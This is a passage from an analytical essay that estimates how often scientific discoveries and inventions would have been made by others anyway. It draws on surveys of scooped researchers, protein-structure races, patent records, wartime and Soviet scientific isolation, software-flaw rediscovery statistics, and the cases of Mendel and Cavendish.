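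The index can also miss real multiples. *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption Provides an Innovative Way to Identify and Credit Research Breakthroughs*, from the University of Virginia, explains that if two teams make a discovery simultaneously and one cites the other, the index may put one paper at the top and the other at the bottom, or both at the bottom. A cutoff of 0.2 would then remove at least one of the two papers.

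It would remove other breakthroughs too. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was among the ten breakthroughs scientists recommended most in Li and colleagues' survey. It scores only 0.03. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, describe the evidence on the index as mixed. Some studies find that Nobel Prize-winning papers score highly, while others find them no more disruptive than typical benchmark papers. Bornmann and colleagues plan to compare the scores with immunologists' judgments of which discoveries were revolutionary.

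The long tail is probably real, since it also appears in the three datasets that do not depend on the index. Its implications for inevitability are much less clear, because all four datasets leave out problems with one finder or none.

### Why researchers choose the same problems

One reason to expect λ to vary is that scientists give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes first. Economists have studied a similar incentive in patent races, where several firms compete for a single patent. Each firm values its whole chance of winning, even though part of that chance comes at the expense of rivals who would have made the invention anyway. So together the firms can spend more than getting the invention sooner is worth.

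The Poisson model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If every finder is equally likely to be first, a researcher's chance of getting the credit is (1 − e^(−λ))/*n*, while their work raises the chance that anyone solves the problem by about *q*e^(−λ). When λ is 0.03, the chance of credit is 1.5% larger than this increase. When λ is 3, it is more than six times as large, so a crowded problem can keep attracting researchers long after extra people have stopped adding much to the chance of solving it.

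Suppose 200 researchers choose between two problems, and each has a 2% chance of solving whichever one they pick. Solving the minor problem is worth one unit, both to the world and in credit, and solving the major problem is worth five. If all 200 work on the major problem, there is a 98% chance that somebody solves it. Moving 60 of them to the minor problem would lower that only to 94%, and would give the minor problem a 70% chance of being solved. But nobody has a reason to move, because staying earns an average of 0.025 units of credit, while being the only person on the minor problem would earn an average of 0.020.

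The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the same wish for credit can spread scientists out. If every scientist chose the approach most likely to work, nobody would try the others, but a scientist who wants credit may prefer a less promising approach with fewer rivals. In the example, if the major problem is worth only three times as much as the minor one, about 20 researchers switch to the minor problem of their own accord, though the best division would put 73 there.

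Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defended the priority rule in 2003 by arguing that society gains little from a second discovery. This is a good reason to reward only the first, but the researchers in the example already get nothing for coming second, and they still crowd onto the major problem.

Credit can attract people to a problem only if they recognise its importance beforehand. A problem that everyone expects to be important tends to have a high λ, so someone else would probably have solved it if the eventual solver had not. If a result's importance becomes clear only afterwards, just one person may have been looking for it.

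## Surveys and censuses of scooped research

Measuring how often scientists duplicate each other's work requires a sample of people or projects chosen without regard to whether they were duplicated. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed scientists about being "anticipated", which scientists now call being scooped. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) describes his sample as mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists, chosen at random from American universities with graduate programmes. The response rate was 89%, with 1,947 respondents.

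### What scientists remember

Hagstrom (1974), in *Competition in Science*, reported that more than 60% of the scientists surveyed had been scooped at least once in their careers. Clancy gives the figure as 63% and adds that 16% had been scooped more than once. Only 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. Clancy assumes that people are halfway through their projects on average, and so doubles this to about 2.5% per project.

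A rate of 63% for careers is compatible with 2.5% for projects, because a career contains many projects. At 2.5% per project, the chance of being scooped at least once reaches 63% after about 39 projects. If a typical respondent had finished only 20, the rate per project would have to be nearly 5%. The 1.2% figure is probably too low, since scientists who abandon a project after a rival publishes no longer count it as current. The 63% figure may be too high, since people may remember any similar paper as a scoop.

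Repeated scoops were rarer than chance would predict. In a Poisson model where 63% of scientists lose priority at least once, 26% lose it more than once, but the observed share was only 16%. One possible reason is that competition led scientists to change specialty, as Hagstrom found. Someone who moves to a less competitive problem after being scooped is less likely to be scooped again.

Scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to have been scooped. Some of this is because they had more projects that could be scooped. At a 2.5% risk per project, the chance of being scooped at least once is 22% after ten projects and 92% after a hundred. Highly cited scientists may also choose problems that many others want to solve, but they tend to write more papers too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

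Hong and Walsh examine differences between fields by comparing answers to Hagstrom's survey with those from a smaller survey in 1998. Their figures cover secrecy and worry about being scooped, not how often scientists were scooped.

| Field | At least slightly worried, 1966 | 1998 | Not willing to discuss current work with all others, 1966 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
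| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

Worry about being scooped was about equally common in the three fields in 1966, and by 1998 it had risen most in experimental biology. In the 1998 survey, this worry was the best predictor of secrecy. Secrecy can lead to more finished duplicates, because rivals are less likely to learn of each other's work in time to stop.

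### A near-census of protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The data bank keeps the deposit secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper has appeared. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these deposits to find finished projects that a search of published papers would miss.

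They counted a race when two teams solved the same or a very similar protein and the losing team deposited its structure before the winning team released its own, so the losing team had finished before it could see the winner's structure. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013 and the Leiden team on 3 April. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team wrote that the two proteins in the complex sat in essentially the same position in both structures. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have come out about two months later.

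Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. Their 2020 working paper counted 1,630 races. The often-quoted figure of 2.9% is the chance that a deposited project lost a race. It leaves out the winners, so it is not the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, as Clancy describes it.

Only 2.4% of the projects won a race, but this understates how often the first team to solve a protein had another team close behind, because many of the other projects added to a structure that was already public and so could not have won. The data bank sorts proteins that are at least 50% similar into 30,153 groups, with an average of six deposits each. Dividing the 1,611 races by the number of groups suggests that roughly 5% of first structures had a finished rival. This is approximate because the two counts do not cover exactly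 the same years and proteins.

If 5% of proteins had more than one discoverer, λ would be about 0.11, roughly twice the estimate from the 2.9% figure but still far below the 1.4 implied by Ogburn and Thomas's list. With that λ, the Poisson model predicts that 3.6% of races have three or more teams. Hill and Stein report 5.6%, as one would expect if some proteins attract more rivals than others.

Papers on the contested structures were also cited more, averaging 26 citations in five years compared with 17 for the rest. Of these papers, 15% were among the most-cited tenth for their year, compared with 8% of the others. At these rates, about 8% of the most-cited papers came from races. Important structures probably attract more rivals, but citations also partly reflect how many people work on a subject, so papers on a widely studied protein would be cited more even if it were no more important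 than one that few people study.

### Earlier scoops and what losing costs

The 1,611 races leave out teams that were scooped before they deposited anything. Hill and Stein looked for these teams using the date when each team collected its X-ray data. Among the races with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 teams that lost between collecting data and depositing a structure, and 979 that lost after depositing. If the same ratio holds for the other races, the chance of losing between data collection and release was about 8% rather than 2.9%.

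Even this leaves out teams that gave up without depositing a structure. The teams that carried on often changed their papers. Compared with teams scooped after depositing, they took 1.4 years longer and were more likely to cover several proteins. Their titles were less likely to include the word "structure" and more likely to include "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". A reader might see the two published papers as different contributions, although both teams had set out to make the same one.

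The races also give some evidence on how good a replacement would have been. The winning and losing structures were almost identical on the two quality measures that Hill and Stein compared. For example, the average resolution was 2.32 ångströms for winners and 2.33 for losers (lower is better). The losers' structures came out about four months later on average. So in this field, a winner whose rival also finished had typically brought the result forward by a few months, with little or no difference in quality.

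Without a rival, the winning team might have published a better structure, but later. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that proteins which looked promising in advance attracted more competitors, and that teams solved their structures sooner but less well.

The penalty for losing a race was smaller than theories of winner-take-all science imply. The losing teams published 85% of their projects, against 88% for the winners. The losers' work was 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, so the losers received 44% of each pair's citations. Most of the citation gap came from differences in where the papers were published, since it shrank to 4% between papers in the same journal. Over the next five years, the losing scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations, and novices' later work received 34% fewer.

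Most of these duplicates were published, because coming second still earned a good deal of credit. But about one in seven scooped projects remained unpublished, and a historian working from journals would have missed them. The unpublished share is probably higher in fields where a second paper is harder to publish. For example, a second proof of a theorem may add very little, unlike a second measurement of a protein, which is useful as a check.

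Structural biologists expected scooping to be much more common and damaging than it was. The 822 surveyed by Hill and Stein estimated, on average, a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, and expected 59% fewer citations if it happened. The survey question described a very promising project, so the fairest comparison is with papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, where the actual chance was 8%, still less than a third of the estimate. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and they may have been the ones most worried about competition. They may also have counted any paper that made theirs less novel as a scoop, not just one with the same structure.

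### Duplicates in published papers

Few other fields have a record of unpublished projects, so researchers have had to look for signs that two published papers contain the same idea. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in evolutionary medicine by collecting the terms used in papers from 1991 to 2006 and searching papers from 2007 to 2011 for new ones. Clancy reports that they found 3,488 new keywords that appeared again in at least one later year. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the keyword in the same year.

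Clancy thinks this overstates independent discovery, because the same author may have used the new word in two papers. He guesses the true rate is 2–3%, which would be right if about half to two thirds of the 197 keywords were such cases.

A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared result. Most of the new words came from other fields, and two papers that borrow the same concept may apply it to different diseases. The method also misses pairs of papers that report the same finding in familiar words. The 5.6% therefore measures how often people bring in the same concept, a looser standard than solving the same protein's structure.

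In *Idea Twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard used citations instead. If later authors keep citing the same two papers together in one set of brackets, they probably regard both as sources for the same point. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. According to Clancy, paired papers tend to have similar texts and to come out close together, often back to back in the same journal issue, as one would expect of simultaneous discoveries.

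PubMed held 29.3 million papers, or 2,700 for every pair. But most of these papers may not have been eligible for matching, because each member of a pair needed at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full text. If a tenth of PubMed's papers were eligible, at most 0.7% of the eligible papers belonged to a pair, but the figure could be as high as 7% if only a hundredth were. Without the number of eligible papers, Bikard's collection, like Merton's, lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

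Hill and Stein add that Bikard's method misses races in which the loser gave up or the winner took nearly all the citations. The second kind of race is probably more common when the teams differ in reputation. In Hill and Stein's data, a well-regarded laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-regarded one received 46%.

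In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku and Yong-Yeol Ahn describe a way to find simultaneous discoveries even when nobody has cited the two papers together. They trained a model on chains of citations among more than 55 million papers to produce two lists of numbers for each paper, one representing the work it draws on and the other the work that draws on it. Two papers are candidate twins if their second lists are very similar, meaning that they led to similar research. They also examined the ten papers whose scores differed most between their method and the older disruption index. All ten involved either independent discoveries of the same thing or one discovery that its authors had split between papers.

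Looking for pairs of papers that led to similar research is a good way to find possible duplicates, but two papers can also do so because they solved different halves of one problem. Someone has to read the papers and rule this out before the number of pairs can be treated as a duplication rate.

### From a scoop rate to a twenty-year wait

Clancy estimates that a dropped idea has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished for twenty years, assuming a constant 2–3% chance of publication each year. He considers this annual rate high, partly because his figures for patents are far lower. At 0.1% a year, the idea would have a 98% chance of remaining unpublished over the same period.

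The protein data suggest that 2–3% a year is too low, at least for structural biology. The 2.9% covers only the months between deposit and release. If that period averages four months, the annual rate is about 8.5%, and the chance that the structure is still missing after twenty years falls to 17%. Over the longer period between data collection and release, about two years, the chance of losing is 8%. That is roughly 4% a year, which leaves a 44% chance that the structure is still missing after twenty years.

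| Basis for the rate | Annual rediscovery probability | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy, two-year project | 1–1.5% | 74–82% |
| Clancy, one-year project | 2–3% | 54–67% |
| Proteins, data collection to release | about 4% | about 44% |
| Proteins, deposit to release | about 8.5% | about 17% |
| Clancy, important work | 10% | 12% |

Of the two protein rates, the 4% is probably the better guide because it covers more of a project. It is still likely an underestimate, since it leaves out teams that gave up and includes many deposits that could not have been first. For the most prominent proteins, the 8% chance of being scooped in the last few months alone suggests a rate above the 10% a year that Clancy tries for important work.

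These rates may not hold for twenty years. Rivals often start at about the same time, because a new instrument or an earlier result has made a problem solvable, and those who fail may move on to other problems. If the chance of rediscovery is 8.5% a year for three years and 1% a year after that, a result has a 65% chance of not being rediscovered within twenty years, close to the top of Clancy's range. A study of races that last a few months cannot distinguish this from a steady 8.5%, although the two imply very different losses.

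A scoop rate also counts only the rivals who were already working on the same problem. Hill and Stein describe how early crystallographers, then a small community, followed an honour system that discouraged anyone from starting on a protein that a colleague was known to be studying. The system broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. While it lasted, Clancy's calculation would have made these scientists look almost irreplaceable, even though a colleague might have taken over a protein as soon as one of them dropped it.

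The rate also depends on how similar two results must be to count as the same. A protein has one structure to find, and 91% of teams use the same technique to find it. In economics, Hill and Stein note, several papers on the effect of a minimum wage may appear close together but differ so much in method and setting that the first does not scoop the rest. As with the steamboat, a strict definition makes each of them a singleton, though a government deciding whether to raise the minimum wage might learn nearly as much from any one of them. If counting such substitutes doubled the annual rate from 3% to 6%, the chance that a result still had no match after twenty years would fall from 54% to 29%.

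## Patents, secrecy and separated scientific communities

Rivals usually stop looking for a result once it is published, so the number of duplicates depends on how long results stay hidden. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else rediscovers an invention. The chance that somebody duplicates it while it is hidden is 7% if the inventor publishes after 18 months, and 64% if it stays hidden for twenty years.

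### Patent contests and rejections

Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, not to whoever applied first. When independent applicants claimed the same invention at about the same time, the patent office had to hold an interference, a proceeding in which judges used laboratory notebooks and testimony to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by about 6.3 million applications to get a rate of 0.02%, about a hundredth of the 2–3% scoop rate he uses for scientific papers.

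Most of the 1,329 cases seem to have been real duplicates. Judges found that the inventions were not the same in only 3.5% of them, and that one side had taken the invention from the other in only one case. But many duplicates never led to an interference. The applicants generally had to file within three months of each other, a rule meant to exclude people who had copied a published application. At the same rate, a one-year window would raise the share only to about 0.08%, so this rule explains little of the shortfall. It probably mattered more that the second inventor had to apply for a patent and an examiner had to notice the overlap.

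An interference also required the two inventions to match closely. In February 2017, the judges found no interference between the Broad Institute and the University of California over the gene-editing technique CRISPR, because the claimed inventions did not overlap. Yet if either group had never existed, the other's work would still have given biologists much of what they wanted.

Some of the inventors in these contests were not fully independent, even though they applied separately. Ganguli and colleagues found that rival inventors were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely as comparable pairs of inventors in the same technology to live in the same area. In one case, a team at Allergan in Irvine, California, had an idea in 1985 for attaching the side struts of an artificial eye lens more firmly. Larry Blake, who owned a small company in Irvine, got the same method to work in August 1987, four months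 before the team did, and won the patent. He had consulted for Allergan on a different project until that April, and an employee testified that anyone could walk in and out of the building where the team did its experiments. Blake's work brought the method forward by only four months, and he might never have thought of it without the Allergan team.

The rate of duplication is much higher when measured by rejected applications. *Patents Used in Patent Office Rejections as Indicators of Value* (Cotropia and Schwartz, 2025) studies how often examiners used an existing patent as grounds for rejecting a later application. Clancy uses a sample from a 2018 draft of the paper, covering 1.4 million patents issued from 1999 to 2007. Between 2008 and 2017, examiners cited about 14% of these patents when they rejected a later application as not new.

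Applicants who claimed too much can often narrow the claim and try again, so a rejection does not always mean that somebody has reinvented the whole patent. Clancy therefore looks at a separate set of applications, of which 56% received a novelty rejection at some point and 32% never became patents. At most, then, 57% of the applications with a novelty rejection failed for lack of novelty. Taking 57% of 14% gives 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year. At that rate, a missing invention would have an 85% chance of still being missing after twenty years.

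The 8% could be too low even as a count of failed applications, though Clancy treats it as an upper limit. One patent can block several applications, and if it blocks two that each have a 57% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 82%. Applicants who narrow their claims and succeed may also have reinvented the original before they found out about it. And because the count only includes rejections from 2008 onward, it leaves out the first nine years of a patent issued in 1999, when rivals were least likely to have heard of it. But as Clancy notes, some rejected applicants knew of the earlier patent and tried to get a slightly altered copy past the examiner.

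The rate is higher still if an obvious variation counts as a duplicate. According to *Judging Patents by Their Rejection Use* (2018), a Written Description blog post about the draft, examiners used nearly 700,000 patents to reject later applications either as not new or as obvious. If these were all among the same 1.4 million patents, they make up about half of that group.

| What counts as a duplicate | Share of applications or patents | Period covered |
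|---|---|---|
| A formal contest over the same invention | 0.02% | usually 3 months |
| A later application rejected as not new, and never granted | about 8% | a decade |
| A later application rejected as not new | 14% | a decade |
| A later application rejected as not new or as obvious | about 50% | a decade |

The lowest rate in the table is the best guide to how often two people make legally identical inventions at the same time. The higher rates are a better guide to whether a similar product would have existed anyway. However, an obviousness rejection may rest on several patents combined, none of which would have been a substitute for the later invention.

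### What earlier publication changed

A change in American law provides a test of how much duplication happens because inventors don't know about each other's work. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the patent office began publishing them by default after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) compared patents filed in the month before the change with those filed in the month after. Patents filed after the change blocked 10–13% fewer claims in later American applications. Across all the study's methods, in both American and European data, the reduction ranged from 3% to 14%.

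Two checks make this result more convincing. Lück and colleagues found no significant change for applicants who asked the office to keep their applications secret under the new law, after matching their patents to similar earlier ones. They also found that few of the rejections came from inventors or firms repeating their own work. Inventors blocked their own later applications at a rate of 0.2% and firms at about 0.5%, compared with 11% for all patents.

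Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that after the same change, very similar patents overlapped less, while more distant but related patents overlapped more. One would expect this if close rivals read the published applications and moved away from them, while people in neighbouring areas borrowed the ideas.

Ignorance may explain more of the duplication at the patent office than Clancy infers. Clancy attributes only a small part to it, since most of the rejections continued after the change. But the change, which brought publication forward by about two years, still left the first 18 months secret, and a rival who finished the work in that time could no longer avoid duplicating it. The drop in rejections is therefore a minimum for the share of duplicates that result from ignorance. It is also uncertain how much research the change prevented.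 Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending or in the number of patents, and they acknowledge that applicants may just have stopped submitting claims that were bound to fail.

### Enemy scientists in the First World War

In 1914 the First World War split most of the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and after the war the Allies boycotted Central scientists until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the entry stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long after publication they arrived. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

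After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall similarly, so most scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite an enemy.

Iaria and colleagues then measured whether the two camps kept studying the same things. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its own country, from the rest of its camp and from the enemy camp, using a program that matches related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to titles from home. The relative fall was 0.46 during the war, 0.53 during the boycott and 0.43 in the years after it, so the camps had hardly begun to converge by 1930.

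This divergence would have made duplication less likely, but it does not show how often each camp rediscovered the other's results. Titles had been similar before the war partly because scientists in Berlin and Paris read and responded to each other's papers. Once that stopped, their topics could have diverged even if each camp still rediscovered the other's main results.

The scientists' output is better evidence that the camps did not quickly replace each other's work. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' annual output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The drop was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Losing access to foreign research should have mattered much less if colleagues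 at home had been about to make the same discoveries. But these scientists lost a stream of results, along with methods and advice, so the 30% fall doesn't measure how long any one result would have taken to replace.

### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet and American mathematicians worked apart for much longer. Soviet authorities opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish outside the country. In 1936 the newspaper Pravda attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, whose alleged offences included saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian.

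Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted papers in each field from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers as the Soviets overall. But the Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics.

Borjas and Doran attribute these differences mainly to history. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov attracted talented students, including Vladimir Arnold, for four decades. Americans did far less work in the subfields the two men developed than the size of American mathematics would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott played a similar role in the topology of manifolds, and Soviet mathematicians never produced a comparable body of work. These examples suggest that somebody who starts a school may be much harder to replace than somebody who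 proves one of its theorems. Politics also played a part. Working in statistics could be dangerous in the Soviet Union because it involved sensitive data, so the lack of Soviet duplicates in that field is weak evidence of how hard the results were to find.

Some of the Soviet work was still new to Americans decades later. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even for papers published before the collapse, the share was 40% higher than the earlier trend implied.

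Clancy points out that if his 2–3% rate held and the two communities had been completely isolated, Americans would have been unaware of most Soviet discoveries. But the isolation was only partial, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. As a more direct test, he suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West and looking for American equivalents. This would give a rediscovery rate for important results, which citations and paper counts cannot provide.

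After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They were among the most productive in their country. American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work then became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

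Clancy mentions that the Soviet results may have added little because Americans already had equivalents, or because the most important ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain earlier. The total could also have stayed level even if every Soviet theorem was new, because universities had a limited number of posts and journals had limited space. Someone else can fill a mathematician's post even when nobody else would have proved the same theorems.

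### Hidden results with known dates

In a few cases, both the hidden discovery and its rediscovery have dates, so we can calculate the lag. The best documented case is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal paper of January 1970 that this was possible, but had no practical method. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one that relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over a public channel.

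GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, came up with a different public-key scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in 1976, so the idea had at least two independent origins outside GCHQ. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA.

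The time from the idea to a working method depended on how many people knew of the problem. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's paper to Cocks's method, but RSA came about five months after Diffie and Hellman published their paper, which any mathematician could read.

In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, introduced what computer scientists now call NP-completeness. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and a fast way of solving it would yield a fast way of solving every other problem with easily checked solutions. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, published an equivalent discovery in 1973. He had lectured on his ideas before that, so the gap between the two discoveries was probably shorter than two years.

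Linear programming is a method for making the best use of limited resources, such as machines and raw materials. Leonid Kantorovich published a version of it in a booklet in Leningrad in 1939, after a plywood enterprise asked for help with planning. George Dantzig developed it independently for the US Air Force in 1947, along with the simplex method, an efficient way to solve such problems. Western researchers were largely unaware of Kantorovich's booklet until the late 1950s. Dantzig's general method came eight years after Kantorovich's, but the American Frank Hitchcock had published an important special case, on the cheapest way to ship goods, in 1941.

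Borjas and Doran add an example from space research. Soviet scientists used rockets to discover a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959. In January 1962, NASA announced that it had discovered the same belt with a satellite launched the previous August. English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960, but apparently nobody involved had read them.

| Result | First discovery | Independent rediscovery | Lag |
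|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Public key agreement | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |
| NP-completeness | Cook, 1971 | Levin, 1973 | at most 2 years |
| Linear programming | Kantorovich, 1939 | Dantzig, 1947 | 8 years |
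| Radiation belt | Soviet rockets, 1959 | American satellite, 1961 | about 2 years |

The average lag is about four years, which implies an annual rediscovery probability of about 25% in the constant-rate model. That is almost certainly too high for hidden results in general, because the table, like the historical lists, leaves out results that nobody has rediscovered, and agencies may still be keeping some of these secret. The three cryptography lags also aren't independent evidence, because the later methods grew out of the general idea.

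### Secret flaws in software

Software flaws give researchers hundreds of hidden discoveries to study instead of a handful. Governments and companies keep some flaws secret to exploit them, and other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day.

Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often different people independently find the same software flaw. For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied 207 flaws from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. According to the news site CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found that 15–20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within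 a year. For Android, the rate was 20% within 90 days, about 23 times RAND's figure for the same period.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers could observe in each study. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about rediscovery by foreign agencies, which would also keep their discoveries secret. The Harvard study used flaws that people had reported to software makers, whose records show when a second person reports the same flaw.

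The flaws also differed. Many people search widely used programs such as Android and Chrome, often for a reward, so λ should be high for those programs. Flaws worth keeping secret for years may be ones that few people are likely to find. The data that reached the researchers could also be a biased selection. On his blog hboeck, the journalist Hanno Böck objects that companies may share such records only when the results suit them. A company that depends on secret flaws would presumably prefer a low rate.

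Herr, Ablon and colleagues emphasise in their conference panel slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the rediscovery rate depends strongly on the time interval. The Android data show why it is risky to convert a rate for one interval into a rate for another. If rediscovery continued at a constant pace, 20% in 90 days would become 26% in 120 days and 60% in a year, but the actual figure after 120 days was only just above 21%. Rediscovery may slow because makers fix the flaws they hear about, or because people who use the same new search tool tend to find the same flaws at about the same time.

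RAND's figures do not fit a constant rate either. At 5.7% a year, the average wait would be more than 17 years, but flaws in the collection lasted only 6.9 years on average before becoming public, which implies a rate of about 14%. The 40% found after 14 years may also be too low, since flaws that entered the collection late had much less time to be found.

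## Neglected results and how long rediscovery took

A published result that nobody uses has almost the same effect as an undiscovered one. If someone later makes the same discovery, the years in between are an estimate of how long the world would have waited without the first discoverer. The estimate is good only if hardly anyone used the first result and the second discoverer worked independently. Both conditions are open to doubt even in the best-known case.

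### Mendel's laws, 1866 to 1900

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed varieties of pea and counted the offspring. When he crossed tall plants with short ones, all the offspring were tall, but about a quarter of the next generation were short. He concluded that traits pass from parent to offspring as separate units instead of blending, and published this in 1866. According to the article *Johann Gregor Mendel*, several publications mentioned his paper over the next 34 years, but nobody understood its main point. In 1900 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries, the German Carl Correns and the Austrian Erich von Tschermak reported matching results from their own crosses.

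Correns, de Vries and Tschermak all insisted that they had read Mendel only after reaching their own conclusions. But Correns had come across the paper in 1896, according to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*. He had also studied under Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, and *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* reports that he knew that Nägeli and Mendel had worked together closely. De Vries published first and mentioned Mendel in a footnote, and *Johann Gregor Mendel* raises the possibility that he was not truthful about how much he owed Mendel. Tschermak's claim is weaker still, and *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* counts only the other two as rediscoverers. If reading Mendel helped any of them interpret their data, the wait without his paper would have been longer than 34 years.

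In the constant-rate model, one wait of 34 years suggests an annual rediscovery probability of about 3%. But at a constant 0.03 expected rediscoveries a year, the chance of two or more in a given year would have been about one in 2,300, and the chance of three less than one in 200,000. The rate must have been very low for decades and high by 1900. The publications were bunched partly because Correns wrote up his results after reading de Vries. But Correns must have started his experiments well before then, because Mendel's ratios appear only in the second generation after a cross.

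The molecular biologist Gunther Stent explains in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) that biologists in the 1860s could not connect Mendel's units to anything they knew about anatomy and were unfamiliar with his use of statistics. By the end of the century, they had seen chromosomes divide under the microscope, and statistics had become common in biology. *100 years of the theory of the gene* recounts that August Weismann had also argued by then that only the germ cells carry inheritance.

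Without Mendel, then, genetics would probably have started at about the same time. A commenter in the thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* draws the same conclusion and doubts that his work had much counterfactual impact. The work could have had far more if botanists had taken it up in 1866. Some historians blame the journal's small circulation, or the fact that Mendel stopped his research after he became abbot. But Nägeli corresponded with him for seven years and, according to *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, received seed samples and instructions for repeating the work, which he never did. If the best-qualified botanist in Europe had the evidence and made no use of it, a larger circulation might not have helped much.

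### Cavendish's unpublished experiments

The physicist Henry Cavendish experimented on electricity from 1771 to 1781 but published only two papers about it. He left 20 packets of notes when he died in 1810, and James Clerk Maxwell published them in 1879. According to *Editing Cavendish* (Falconer, 2015), the notes show that Cavendish had confirmed that electrical repulsion weakens with the square of the distance, at least ten years before Charles-Augustin Coulomb, who usually gets the credit. He had also found that a device for storing charge holds more if its plates are separated by glass instead of air, which Michael Faraday later rediscovered. According to Cambridge University Press, Cavendish also found what is now called Ohm's law.

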